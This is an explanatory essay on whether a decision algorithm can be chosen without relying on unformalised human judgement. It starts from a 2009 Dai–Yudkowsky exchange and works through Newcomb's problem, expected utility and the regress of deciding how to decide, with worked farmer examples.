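# Can a decision algorithm be chosen without relying on unformalised human judgement?

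## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A decision algorithm is a program that takes in a description of a choice and outputs one of the options. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, offers several rules that such a program could follow, and the rules disagree about some cases. So anyone who wants to build a good decision-maker, or to be one, has to choose an algorithm first. Their method of choosing looks like another decision algorithm, and somebody can ask why they should trust it. In practice people eventually stop asking and rely on their own considered judgement. A short argument in the comments of a 2009 blog post was about whether anything could replace that judgement.

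### The 2009 exchange

On 25 July 2009, a contributor to LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, posted "Freaky Fairness", a scheme by which programs that can read each other's source code might divide their winnings. The contributor then joked that, on a very naive reading, all future AIs would have to share one coding convention, and wondered whether it would be tabs or spaces. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, took the joke as an example of a serious problem. Any person can see that indentation shouldn't affect who gets the money, and the question is whether an AI could see it too.

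Dai wrote that programmers can give a machine a decision algorithm, but asked whether they can also teach it to think about decision algorithms. He meant judging which concept of fairness, interpretation of probability or prior (the probabilities an agent starts from before it has any evidence) is better than another. If programmers can't teach a machine to do this, they must choose all of those answers themselves, and he thought ordinary humans were unlikely to reach high confidence in every one. As far as he knew, nobody had even proposed a way to write the process of philosophy as an algorithm.

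Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was working on his own decision theory at the time. He answered, "The further you go back, the more compact the problem becomes." He had in mind a program that searches through many decision algorithms and picks the best, much as the chess computer Deep Blue searched for good moves. He granted that finding such a starting point is harder and more confusing than supplying the answers one at a time, but there would be less to write.

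Dai wasn't convinced. He said the right decision algorithm might well be short, at least in an idealised form like AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. But choosing between decision algorithms seemed to draw on most areas of philosophy, and he asked whether Yudkowsky had the intuition that philosophy itself could be formalised compactly.

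Yudkowsky replied that these may not be two problems. If people solve the decision problem, and the resulting algorithm "just replicates itself" when they tell it to decide between decision algorithms, then the philosophy that seemed to stand behind the algorithm was never behind it. He called such an algorithm "quining", after the quine, a program that outputs its own source code without reading it from outside, and said that it could plausibly represent having "hit bottom". He wanted to avoid choosing by a higher criterion (a standard for comparing algorithms rather than ordinary acts) with only human wisdom to apply it. If the algorithm leaves some dilemmas unresolved, he added, the bottom is further down, and the theorist should step back and compact further. He expected the functional parts of philosophy in general to have a compact formal statement and the rest to be "our own confusion".

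Dai had three answers to this. He first pointed out that there are infinitely many quining algorithms. He granted that requiring an algorithm to reproduce itself rules out many badly broken candidates, but argued that people would still have to rely on their own wisdom to choose among the rest.

Dai then asked how anyone would know that no dilemmas were left. His example was the Solomonoff prior, which spreads probability over all the patterns a computer program could generate and favours those with shorter programs. It therefore assumes that the universe is computable. Dai said that Yudkowsky had once thought this assumption harmless, and hoped he had since changed Yudkowsky's mind. Yet an algorithm with that prior built in could still be quining. Dai's earlier mailing-list message, *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (Dai, 2007), had argued that there are infinitely many such priors, one for each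 universal Turing machine (an abstract computer able to run any program), and that nobody knows what a justification for preferring one would even look like. It added that computation is only a small part of mathematics.

Dai's last answer was that human philosophy often goes wrong but tolerates and corrects its errors, and he knew of no proposed decision algorithm that does the same. A typical algorithm given the wrong prior or the wrong utility function (the numbers that express how much it values each outcome) keeps using it without detecting the mistake. People can somehow sense such mistakes. He thought that builders would have to understand this ability and program it into an AI before they could call the AI safe.

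Yudkowsky suggested, with a hedge, that an algorithm is correct if people have solved the decision problem and the solution then picks itself. Dai's point that infinitely many algorithms output themselves is close to decisive against self-reproduction as the only condition. It is weaker against the two conditions together, because most of those algorithms presumably don't solve the decision problem. But the suggestion then depends mostly on the first condition, and somebody has to be able to tell when it holds. Yudkowsky's test for that was whether any dilemmas were left over, so Dai's question about how to recognise them is more damaging than his point about infinity.

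Dai held that nobody had formalised the human ability to do philosophy. He did not think this was impossible, and he wanted somebody to do it. He has kept returning to the subject. Forethought's interview with him, *could ai help solve philosophy*, discusses whether people must work out what philosophical reasoning is before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future.

### Priors, utilities and expected utility

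A decision problem consists of a set of options, a set of possible states of the world, and the value, or utility, of each option in each state. For example, a farmer can harvest today or wait a week for the crop to ripen. Waiting gives a better harvest if the week stays dry, but a storm would flatten most of the crop. The farmer has seen no forecast and assigns prior probabilities of 0.7 to a dry week and 0.3 to a storm. The utilities below are on an arbitrary scale.

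| | Dry week (0.7) | Storm (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest today | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait a week | 100 | 10 | 73 |

The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities across the possible states, weighted by each state's probability. It is written EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s), where a is the option and the sum is over all states s. Waiting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73. This is more than 60, so a farmer who maximises expected utility waits.

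Changing either ingredient can reverse the answer. A farmer in debt, who would lose the farm if the crop were ruined, might value the storm outcome at −40 instead of 10. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 40 = 58, so by the same rule this farmer should harvest today.

Priors also affect what an agent learns from evidence. Suppose the barometer falls, as it does before 80 per cent of storms and 20 per cent of dry weeks. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a storm rises from 0.3 to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. The value of waiting drops to about 43, so the original farmer now harvests. A neighbour with the same utilities began with a storm probability of only 0.05. The same barometer reading raises it to about 0.17, so waiting is still worth about 84 and the neighbour waits. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but the rule does not determine which of them started from the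 better prior.

Suppose, finally, that somebody gives storms a prior of exactly zero. Then no barometer reading can change it, since zero times anything is zero. Dai objects to the Solomonoff prior for this reason. An agent that gives no probability to an uncomputable universe can't discover by ordinary updating that it lives in one, and it will show no sign of trouble. A decision algorithm here includes its prior and utility function, so two programs that both maximise expected utility can be different algorithms and act very differently.

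### Newcomb's problem

Harvesting neither changes the weather nor provides evidence about it, so rival decision theories agree about what the farmer should do. They disagree when an act is evidence for a state that it doesn't help cause. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding 1,000 dollars and an opaque one. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied the agent and forecast its choice. The predictor put 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Its forecasts are right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. The contents of the boxes are now fixed. The agent's utility equals the number of dollars it receives.

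Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the results. It weights each state by its probability given the act, P(s | a). One-boxing would be excellent news about the opaque box:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000 dollars.
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 dollars.

So an agent following EDT takes one box, and would do so with any predictor more than 50.05 per cent accurate.

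Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act expected to cause the best results. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box, so the probability that it holds the million, p, must be the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000p dollars and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000 dollars. Two-boxing is worth 1,000 dollars more whatever p is, so an agent following CDT takes both boxes.

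Defenders of the two theories accept each other's arithmetic and agree that one-boxers will, on average, leave with far more money. They disagree about which probabilities to use, and further calculation of the same kind will not settle that.

Other cases count against EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, an inherited lesion causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking, so smokers get cancer more often even though smoking does not cause it. If the agent applies EDT in the simplest way, they give up a harmless pleasure because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion, although giving it up can't change whether they have it. Most people find that silly. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who has already noticed the craving learns nothing more from the act, but the case has kept many philosophers in favour of causal decision theory.

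*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) proposes a way to get the favourable verdict in both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. The theory extends the diagrams that causal theorists use to include correlated computations, and it treats the decision-maker as one of those computations. If the predictor's forecast depended on the same computation that now produces the choice, the forecast varies with the choice. The agent therefore takes one box, but in problems built like the smoking lesion it still gives the same answer as causal decision theory.

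### A criterion and a procedure

The name of a decision theory can refer to a criterion or a procedure. As a criterion, causal decision theory (CDT) is the claim that an act is rational only if it can be expected to cause the best results. As a procedure, CDT is the program an agent would run if it always worked out which act meets that criterion and then performed it. Academic philosophers mostly mean the criterion, while people who write about AI more often mean the procedure.

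Someone can accept CDT as the criterion and still refuse to install it as the procedure. For example, an engineer who is convinced of CDT might be programming a machine that will face Newcomb's problem next week. The predictor will inspect the finished program tomorrow. Installing a one-boxing program today will cause the predictor to fill the opaque box, with 99 per cent reliability, so by CDT's standard the engineer should install one. This is consistent because the engineer applies the criterion to the act of programming, which comes before the prediction.

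The opening question therefore has two readings. It could be about how anybody could establish the correct criterion of rational choice. A program that prints its own source code seems to have little bearing on that, because an agent using a false criterion might still approve of it. The question could also be about which program to build or run. Self-reproduction matters much more on this reading, because an agent that would replace its algorithm at the first opportunity will not run it for long. Yudkowsky's suggestion is most plausible on this second reading. Dai's examples involve both. He talks about programs, but calling a program's prior "wrong" means measuring it against a standard that the program itself may not contain.

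Some people doubt that the distinction goes deep. They argue that the rules of arithmetic are the same for a person and a pocket calculator, so what makes a decision good should not depend on whether it takes place in a brain or a machine, or on whether somebody makes it directly or delegates it. That seems right, but a standard for grading choices is still different from a method for producing them. The same difference exists in arithmetic, where a person can get a sum right by guessing. Anyone who doubts that there are facts about what is rational can drop the search for a true criterion and keep the practical question of what to build.

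Dai's own framing of decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, also from 2009, shows how the two readings are connected. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code S and a string X that contains all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must choose an output string Y. "Run S" correctly describes what will happen, but it doesn't help someone decide what S should be.

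### What "unformalised" means

A judgement is formalised when someone has written a rule for it that is precise enough for a machine to apply. Given the farmer's prior and utilities, the choice between harvesting and waiting is completely formalised, but the choice of prior is formalised only if the farmer has a further rule for it. People use unformalised judgement when they reach a verdict without being able to state a rule that would reproduce it, though they may give good reasons for the verdict. Calling a judgement unformalised doesn't imply that it is irrational or that no rule could capture it.

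It also doesn't matter where the judgement takes place. Dai's later post *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* describes three ways AI builders could deal with open philosophical problems. They could solve the problems beforehand and code in the solutions. They could have the AI use the minds of human philosophers as a black box, without anyone understanding what those minds are doing. Or they could understand philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm. The black-box AI would still depend on unformalised human judgement, even if it ran with no living person present.

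Every algorithm also depends on human judgement in the trivial sense that people thought of it, but that isn't at issue here. A mathematician may find a proof by hunch and analogy, and a checker can then go through it line by line without sharing the hunch. The open question is whether a proposed decision algorithm could similarly be certified by something other than a sense that it seems right.

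Yudkowsky's own writing from the period relies on both kinds of support. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* he said that his approach, set up correctly, would solve 95 per cent of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature, meaning that it would give answers that are reflectively consistent, "epistemically intuitive" and systematically winning. Reflective consistency, roughly the property that an agent would not wish to rewrite itself to choose differently, might be tested formally. So might winning, once somebody has decided which problems count and how to score them. Whether an answer is intuitive depends on how it strikes a person. The 2010 paper also recommends the theory on both grounds, because it gets its results "for reasons similar to human intuition" and because agents following EDT or CDT would choose to imitate it on a large class of problems if they had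 the option. This shows how much informal judgement went into the work, though it does not make Yudkowsky inconsistent, since he presented quining as a sign that the work is finished and he did not think it was.

### The claims left to test

Neither man proved anything in the exchange, and several of the claims are independent of one another, so a reader could agree with Yudkowsky on some and with Dai on others.

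- A program that chooses between decision algorithms could be more compact than the answers it replaces. Dai's doubt was that a competent chooser would need most of philosophy inside it.
- Choosing an algorithm is at bottom the same problem as choosing an act. If it is, a good enough decision theory already covers its own selection, and the demand for a further method lapses.
- An algorithm that selects itself needs no higher criterion. This depends on whether self-selection is evidence of correctness or only of stability, and on which decision theories recommend themselves in the first place.
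- Infinitely many algorithms reproduce themselves, and they differ in ways people care about. The count is the easy part. What needs showing is that no formal condition added to self-reproduction would narrow the field to one, or to a group whose differences don't matter.
- Leftover dilemmas show that a theory's foundations are incomplete. Even if so, Dai's question remains: how would anyone recognise that none are left?
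- Human philosophy can detect errors in priors, utility functions and theories of fairness that a decision algorithm would never notice. If people do have this ability, it might be a procedure that nobody has written down yet, or it might resist being written down at all. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, a later post by Dai, finds it surprising that humans have it, since evolution had no evident reason to supply it and highly intelligent minds without it are possible.

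## The regress of deciding how to decide

If people need a method for choosing between decision algorithms, they presumably need a method for choosing that method too, and so on without end. Philosophers and economists have worked on this regress for decades, usually under a single name, but it is three problems, and a good answer to one can be no help with the other two.

The farmer who has to harvest today or wait a week could run into all three kinds of regress. The regress of cost arises because working out whether to wait takes time, so the farmer may wonder how much time to spend on the question, and then how long to spend deciding that. In the regress of uncertainty, the farmer has plenty of time but can't tell whether to go by the average outcome or the worst one, and doesn't know how a sensible person acts when unsure about that. In the regress of justification, the farmer is sure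 that averages are the right guide, but a neighbour asks why, and then asks the same about every answer. This last regress is the closest to what Dai and Yudkowsky were arguing about.

The regress problem may not exist. The philosopher Holly Smith asked whether it does in *Deciding How to Decide* (1991), and *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) still refers readers to her chapter on what the problem could be.

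### The regress of cost

The argument needs four premises.

- C1. Thinking about a choice takes time and effort, and an agent can do it in better or worse ways.
- C2. A choice is rational only if the agent has first made a rational choice about how to think about it.
- C3. Choosing how to think is itself a choice, so C2 applies to it as well.
- C4. Nobody can make infinitely many choices before acting.

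It follows that nobody ever chooses rationally. That is hard to believe, and the usual response is to reject C2. Those who reject it disagree about what should replace it.

Economists met the problem when they tried to model people who can't work everything out. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of expected utility theory, observed that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The natural fix is to count the cost of thinking and assume that people pick the best decision procedure given that cost. But if someone finds it too hard to work out the best act, working out the best procedure will probably be even harder.

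Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) gives a formal answer. In his example, an agent chooses between 100 dollars for certain and a bet that pays 200 dollars unless a particular 500-digit number is prime, in which case it pays nothing. The agent can see the number and knows the rule, so in one sense no information is missing, but people can't tell at a glance whether such a number is prime. Lipman represents this by letting the agent treat both answers as possible, although one is logically impossible, and he models thinking as ruling out impossible states.

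The agent now has more than two options, because testing the number is also an option. The agent may not know how long the test takes or whether the computer can manage it, so buying a book of algorithms or learning another programming language becomes relevant too. Those options bring uncertainties of their own. Lipman describes this growth with two operations. U takes a set of options and returns the agent's uncertainty about them. D takes some uncertainty and returns the options the agent has given that uncertainty, including acting without further thought. Applied repeatedly to a set of ordinary acts A, the operations produce the series A, D(U(A)), D(U(D(U(A)))) and so on. Lipman asks whether the series ever reaches a fixed point, a set O for which O = D(U(O)). Such a set already contains every way of thinking about its own members, so applying the operations again adds nothing.

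He proved that it does. The finite stages are not always enough, and in general the series has to continue transfinitely, with a further stage after all the finite ones and more stages after that. Once the set is closed, the agent doesn't have to pick a procedure at some level outside it. The agent faces one very large choice, in which "take the 100 dollars" and "buy the book first" are compared directly, and Lipman assumes that the agent takes whatever looks best. So he rejects C2, because choosing how to think is part of the choice and doesn't have to come before it.

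The agent in this model never works through the series. Lipman presents that as the economist's task, done to describe completely what the agent could do and how it looks to the agent. His theorem removes an apparent inconsistency from a style of economic modelling, but it would not help anyone faced with the 500-digit number. The agent starts from what Lipman calls a "primitive, gut-level view" of the situation, which still contains all the unformalised judgement, and he allows that an agent's perceptions may be completely wrong.

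Thorstad doubts that models like this describe a problem people have. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement can sensibly ask how to think about the decision, and perhaps how to choose a way of thinking. But each further level takes more effort to work through and brings less benefit, so a problem with transfinitely many levels has little to do with the saver's situation.

Thorstad also objects to the principle, which often accompanies these models, that an act is rational if it results from a rational procedure. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost 1.10 dollars, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Thorstad cites evidence that these people monitor their own thinking quite well, since they take longer over this puzzle than over versions without the trap and feel less sure of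 their answer. Letting quick reasoning go ahead most of the time may be an excellent policy, but their answer is still a mistake.

Thorstad therefore judges each level separately. A consequentialist, for example, could call a hotel booking rational if no other booking has a higher expected utility, and call a way of choosing hotels rational if no other way has a higher expected utility after counting the effort it takes. Neither verdict depends on the other, so C2 is false, and nobody has to solve all the levels at once. The best response to a problem about twelfth-order deliberation may well be to do nothing. This is a convincing answer to the regress of cost, but it assumes a standard to apply at each level, and someone choosing a decision theory is unsure what that standard should be.

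In 2014, Hanti Lin started from the observation that people do stop deliberating, and asked what makes stopping rational. His fairly undemanding condition is that stopping is justified once further deliberation about how to deliberate is no longer obviously better than an act already available. This condition replaces C2, since the agent needn't have reached a verdict at every higher level.

Loui (1989), in *Defeasible Decisions*, had already gone further and given up on finding the best stopping point. He treats each analysis of a decision as an argument that a fuller analysis might defeat. For instance, he considers renting an Alfa Romeo on a work trip, with a 0.4 chance that his department will pay. Counting the expense and the pleasure of driving it, he gets 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4, which beats 2 for an economy car. He then includes his chairman's displeasure, and the figure falls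 to 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × (−4) = 0.8. Another consideration might reverse the answer again. If an analysis can always grow, it isn't clear what would make a stopping point optimal, and Loui accepts that at the highest level "one has to take one's chances".

A decision algorithm could easily copy any of these stopping rules. A chess program with a clock stops when its time runs out, so it avoids an infinite regress. But a programmer has to set the clock, and their reasons for choosing ten seconds over ten minutes will usually mix measurement and hunch. The time and effort that thinking takes explain why judgement must come in somewhere, but not whether that judgement is good.

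### The regress of uncertainty

A person can also be unsure of the standard itself. *Normative Uncertainty & Information Value* (Harris, 2021) describes an official, Ada, who knows exactly how each environmental policy would affect people now and in the future, but not how much weight to give future people. She could follow the weighting she finds most probable, or average over all the weightings. If she doesn't know which of these methods is right, she needs another rule to choose between them, and she may be unsure of that rule too.

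Harris first considers a proposal he finds in Michael Zimmerman's work, that one should go up as far as one can understand and maximise expected value there. He thinks this asks far too much. A man hurrying to an important meeting who notices a five-cent coin on the pavement shouldn't stop and reason to the limit of his abilities about whether to pick it up. Harris's own rule is "when forced, do your best". He points out that thinking further is always an option, so every choice is a forced choice between acting now and thinking more. The man can gain at most five cents by deliberating and would probably pay more than that to avoid being late, so he should stop deliberating almost at once. Ada, with millions of lives at stake, should deliberate for much longer.

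This is sensible advice, but it answers a problem about uncertainty with an argument about the time and effort that deliberation takes. It also relies on an initial judgement, because Harris assumes that people can do their best before deliberating, by judging quickly and intuitively. He says this assumption avoids a further regress over whether to deliberate. He concedes that his rule doesn't help an agent that could think instantly and without effort, but this doesn't trouble him because such an agent is physically impossible.

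The impossible agent is still useful, because it avoids the regress that comes from the time and effort of deliberating but might still face one that comes from uncertainty. In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney builds his argument around an agent like this. She knows every logical truth, takes in new evidence immediately and has perfect access to her own beliefs, but she can still be unsure which moral theory is true.

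Tarsney calls a principle that sorts options into permissible and impermissible ones a norm. Roughly, a first-order norm takes account of what the agent believes about ordinary facts, a second-order norm also takes account of what she believes about right and wrong, and norms of higher orders take account of her beliefs about the norms below them. A simplified version of his argument has these premises:

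- U1. An act is rational only if some true norm permits it and that norm applies to the agent.
- U2. If the agent gives any credence (degree of belief) to a rival norm of the same order that forbids the act, the first norm doesn't apply to her, unless a higher-order norm that does apply permits the act in spite of her doubt.
- U3. Whatever the act, a reasonable agent gives some credence at every order to a norm that forbids it.
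- U4. An agent with unlimited powers of reasoning can at least sometimes act rationally.

These claims can't all be true. The first three imply that the agent looks for permission at one order after another and never finds a norm that applies to her.

U2 expresses what Tarsney calls internalism, the view that a norm binds only agents who believe in it strongly enough. One could soften it by letting people act on a norm they find sufficiently probable. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli instead softened it by distinguishing the doubt people would admit to if asked to bet their lives from the doubt that makes them feel lost. Sepielli has the first kind about the strings of a guitar, but he plays a chord without thinking. On a banjo he has both kinds and can only play by trying. Perhaps a person who doesn't feel lost may simply act. Tarsney notes that Sepielli admitted this explains how people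 manage to act but doesn't show that they aren't being reckless.

### When the levels converge

It would be better if the disagreement faded at higher levels of the regress. Philip Trammell proved in 2021 that it does under certain conditions, and Tarsney treats his theorem as the most promising way to deny U3.

The farmer's choice illustrates the theorem. Harvesting is worth 60, and waiting is worth 100 in a dry week (probability 0.7) or 10 in a storm. The farmer gives equal credence to two theories of how to value a risky act. The averaging theory uses the expected value, and the cautious theory uses the midpoint between the expected value and the worst possible value.

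At the first level, the farmer applies the two theories to the weather. The averaging theory values waiting at 73 and the cautious theory values it at (73 + 10) / 2 = 41.5, so they differ on whether to harvest. At the second level, the farmer applies the same two theories to this disagreement. The averaging theory gives (73 + 41.5) / 2 = 57.25. The cautious theory takes the midpoint between 57.25 and the lower first-level value, 41.5, which is about 49.4. The farmer can repeat this step any number of times.

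| Level | Waiting, averaging theory | Waiting, cautious theory | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.00 | 41.50 | 31.50 |
| 2 | 57.25 | 49.38 | 7.88 |
| 3 | 53.31 | 51.34 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 52.33 | 51.84 | 0.49 |
| Limit | 52 | 52 | 0 |

If x is the averaging theory's value and y the cautious theory's, then (x + 2y) / 3 stays the same at every level while the gap shrinks by three quarters each time. The common limit is therefore (73 + 83) / 3 = 52. Both theories value the certain harvest at 60 at every level, so the farmer should harvest today. The theories agree on this from the second level onwards, long before their values converge. If the harvest had been worth exactly 52, the theories would not have agreed at any finite level, but the calculation above would still show that the options are tied.

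The theorem requires the agent to take only finitely many theories seriously at each level. Each theory must assign every act in every case a value on a shared numerical scale. Each must also be compromising, meaning that when the values from the level below differ, its own value falls strictly between the lowest and highest of them. Convergence along the finite levels also requires that small changes in those values produce only small changes in each theory's own, and that the agent have the same credences in the same theories at every level.

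In outline, the proof starts from the fact that compromising theories raise the lowest value and reduce the highest at each step, so both approach limits. If the limits were different, applying the theories once more at the limit would raise the lowest value by some definite amount. Since the theories respond smoothly, applying them shortly before the limit would raise it by nearly as much. That would carry the lowest value past its own limit, which is impossible, so the two limits must be equal.

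Trammell also proved a version without the smoothness condition and without the same theories at every level. A gap may then survive all the finite levels, and the agent must continue through transfinite ones, as in Lipman's construction. The gap must eventually close, because each time the lowest value rises it passes at least one fraction it hadn't passed before, and there are more transfinite levels than fractions.

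The conditions are easy to break, though. Suppose the farmer is torn between a pessimistic theory, which values every act at its worst possible outcome, and an optimistic one, which values it at its best. At the first level, waiting is worth 10 on the pessimistic theory and 100 on the optimistic one. At the second level, the worst of those values is still 10 and the best is still 100, and the same is true at every higher level. The two values never get closer, so the farmer learns nothing by moving up a level.

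A small credence in a pessimistic theory can also determine the result. Suppose the farmer gives 99 per cent credence to the averaging theory and 1 per cent to the pessimistic theory. The averaging theory's value for waiting is 73 at the first level and 72.37 at the second. It falls just below 60, the value of harvesting, at the twenty-fourth level, and approaches 10 in the limit. The values therefore converge to the pessimistic theory's value, even though the farmer almost entirely rejects that theory. Few people would accept this result. They would reject it as absurd, using an unformalised judgement to overrule the formal procedure.

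Tarsney adds that many serious proposals fail the conditions. For example, "follow the theory you find most probable" doesn't compromise between theories. Some moral theories also rank acts without assigning them numbers, and he thinks an ideal agent should probably take infinitely many theories seriously. So he regards the theorem as interesting and important but not as a general solution, which seems right.

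Even where the theorem applies, the answer depends on the starting credences. Suppose a second farmer has the same crop and the same two theories, but gives 90 per cent credence to the averaging theory instead of 50. The same process then converges on about 67.3, so this farmer should wait. Both farmers have accounted for their uncertainty at every level, yet they do opposite things because they started from different opinions about decision theory. The theorem can't be used to determine which opinion was better.

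The example partly supports Sepielli's view that a leap of faith is better when one is unsure about a rule for dealing with moral uncertainty than when one is unsure about an ordinary moral rule, and better still one level higher. Picking the wrong one of the averaging and cautious theories at the first level could mean misjudging the value of waiting by 31.5 units, but at the fourth level the two differ by only half a unit. This resembles Yudkowsky's hope that the problem gets more compact the further back one goes. But the gap between the optimist and the pessimist is 90 units at every level, so whether it helps to move the judgement upwards depends on the candidate theories.

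### A norm that binds people who reject it

Tarsney himself answers the regress by giving up internalism, and U2 with it. He defends externalism, the view that at least one norm binds agents whatever they believe about it. An agent who doubts such a norm is still bound by it, so she doesn't need a higher-order norm to permit her to follow it.

Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden, are externalists about first-order norms. On this view, if eating meat is in fact permissible and slightly better for the eater, then even someone with excellent reasons to think it seriously wrong ought to eat meat. Tarsney finds this hard to accept and uses a case from Abelard Podgorski to show what is wrong with it.

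An agent can choose a safe option worth 0 or an uncertain one, which leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. She is evenly divided between two moral theories. On the first theory, A is worth 1 and B is worth −2, and on the second, A is worth −2 and B is worth 1. The uncertain option has an expected value of −0.5 on either theory, so first-order externalism requires her to choose the safe option whichever theory is true. But suppose she also knows that A will happen only if the first theory is true, and B only if the second is. Then the uncertain option is certain to be worth 1. A rule that ignores her moral uncertainty therefore makes her choose the option she knows is worse.

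Tarsney therefore moves up a level to the norm that he thinks binds everybody, the enkratic principle. In its simplest form, it requires people to do what they believe they have most reason to do. To cover cases of doubt, he generalises it to maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness means the strength of the objective reasons for an act. In Podgorski's case this gives 1 for the uncertain option and 0 for the safe one, which ranks them correctly.

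Under the principle, what an agent ought to do depends on her beliefs about her reasons, such as whether animals matter morally, but not on her beliefs about rationality. If she is convinced that it is rational always to act on the most probable moral theory, Tarsney thinks she is mistaken and still ought to maximise expected choiceworthiness. He defends this asymmetry by arguing that practical rationality just is responding appropriately to one's beliefs about reasons, and that a belief about what rationality requires is not in itself a belief about reasons.

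He has a second argument for externalism that doesn't depend on any regress. If there is a correct account of rationality, it applies to everyone, including people who think it false. This argument is hard to reject, because the only alternative is to say that nobody can be wrong about what is rational for them, and then it becomes unclear what their beliefs on the subject are about.

However, it is an argument about the criterion of rational choice, and it gives little help to anyone who has to pick a procedure. An engineer who isn't sure about the enkratic principle learns from Tarsney that, if it is true, it binds the engineer anyway. This doesn't tell the engineer whether to program it. Tarsney is undogmatic about the details himself. He uses expected choiceworthiness as a plain example of the kind of principle he means, and says he leans towards a different formula, which forbids an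 option only if some other option does at least as well at every level of choiceworthiness and better at one. (More exactly, the other option must be at least as likely to reach each level, and more likely to reach some level.)

Both solutions also leave open the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. To work out the expected choiceworthiness of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the agent has to know which probabilities to use, and the two camps disagree about that. "Maximise expected choiceworthiness" is compatible with either answer. Trammell's theorem doesn't address the question, because it assumes that the probabilities of the states don't depend on the act. So neither solution selects a decision algorithm in the sense that Dai and Yudkowsky had in mind, even for someone who accepts every premise.

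### The regress of justification

Harris acknowledges that another regress might begin with someone who doesn't accept his rule. He says that he has nothing useful to offer about it and that his opponents don't either. Such a person could be perfectly certain of some other rule, so the difficulty needn't come from doubt. It comes from the demand for a reason:

- J1. A person is justified in using a method only if they have a good reason to prefer it to the alternatives.
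- J2. Telling good reasons from bad takes a further method, and the person must be justified in using that one too.
- J3. A chain of justifications can't go on for ever.
- J4. A chain of justifications can't return to its starting point.

Together these imply that nobody is justified in using any method. The problem is ancient, and epistemologists have responded to it in several ways. Foundationalists stop the chain by denying J2 for some special methods or beliefs, which they say need no further support. Infinitists deny J3. Coherentists deny J4, or at least the picture of a chain, and hold that a belief is justified by belonging to a set whose members support one another.

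In practice, most people stop the regress at some level. This looks arbitrary, since someone else could stop at a different one. A foundationalist has to explain why, for example, the enkratic principle is a better place to stop than the principle of always assuming the worst, without giving a reason that itself needs support. They usually say that the principle is self-evident, or that it seems true to people who have thought about it carefully, which relies on human judgement at the chosen level.

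Infinitism is more plausible than it sounds, because its defenders require only that infinitely many reasons exist, not that anyone recite them. But it is awkward for a finite program, which can hold an endless series of reasons only through a finite rule that generates them, such as "apply the same theories again at the next level". Critics will then ask what justifies the rule, and the program's author will again have to defend a single method.

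The only reason a self-reproducing algorithm supplies for using it comes from using it, which is the smallest possible circular justification. Yudkowsky's phrase "hit bottom" describes the end of the series of questions, though it sounds more like a foundation. The questions stop because asking again produces the same output. The algorithm is therefore a fixed point of the process of choosing, as Lipman's closed set is a fixed point of the process of adding options. But a process can stop for good or bad reasons, so reaching a fixed point does not by itself justify the algorithm.

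A coherentist might say that circular justification is sometimes acceptable. People check their eyesight by touch and their memory against written records, and they value these checks even though each one relies on some human faculty. In ethics, people using the method of reflective equilibrium adjust principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. These circles are acceptable because they have many members, any of which could have disagreed with the rest. An algorithm that assesses itself is a circle with only one member, which gives much less protection against error. Self-assessment is still informative, because an algorithm that rejects itself clearly has a problem. Whether an algorithm deserves any credit for accepting itself depends on how easily a bad one could do the same.

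Harris gives an example which suggests that a norm can very easily choose itself. He describes a norm under which people who are uncertain about norms choose, at every order, the option with the lowest minimum value. He says that this norm always chooses itself, so somebody who adopted it would settle every order of the regress at once. Its slogan would be "When uncertain, always choose the worst option", and if Ada followed it, she would select the policy that she knew to be most catastrophic for everyone, now and in the future.

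Harris's norm clearly fails Yudkowsky's other condition, that the algorithm has solved the decision problem, but this conclusion rests on a human judgement about what Ada should do. Excluding the norm without that judgement requires a test that the norm fails by a standard other than its own.

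## Good performance as the higher criterion

An obvious higher criterion is performance, by which the best decision algorithm is whichever one gets its user the most of what the user wants. Harris's norm may choose itself at every order, but Ada would do terribly by following it. Judging algorithms by performance doesn't seem to need any philosophy, since an engineer could run the candidates, add up the results and install the one with the highest total.

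### What a score has to specify

Adding up the results takes several decisions. Let D be the set of decision problems that count, w(d) the weight of problem d, and V(A, d) the value that algorithm A gets for its user in that problem. Then

Score(A) = Σ w(d) × V(A, d),

where the sum is over every problem d in D. Somebody has to choose the problems and the weights. They also have to say how to work out V, because crediting an algorithm with a result means comparing it with what would have happened under another algorithm, with some things held constant.

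The choice of problems matters because different algorithms do well in different ones. *How can we compare decision theories?*, a LessWrong discussion, opens with the question of which play is best in paper, stone, scissors. No play is best, because whether it wins depends on what the other player does.

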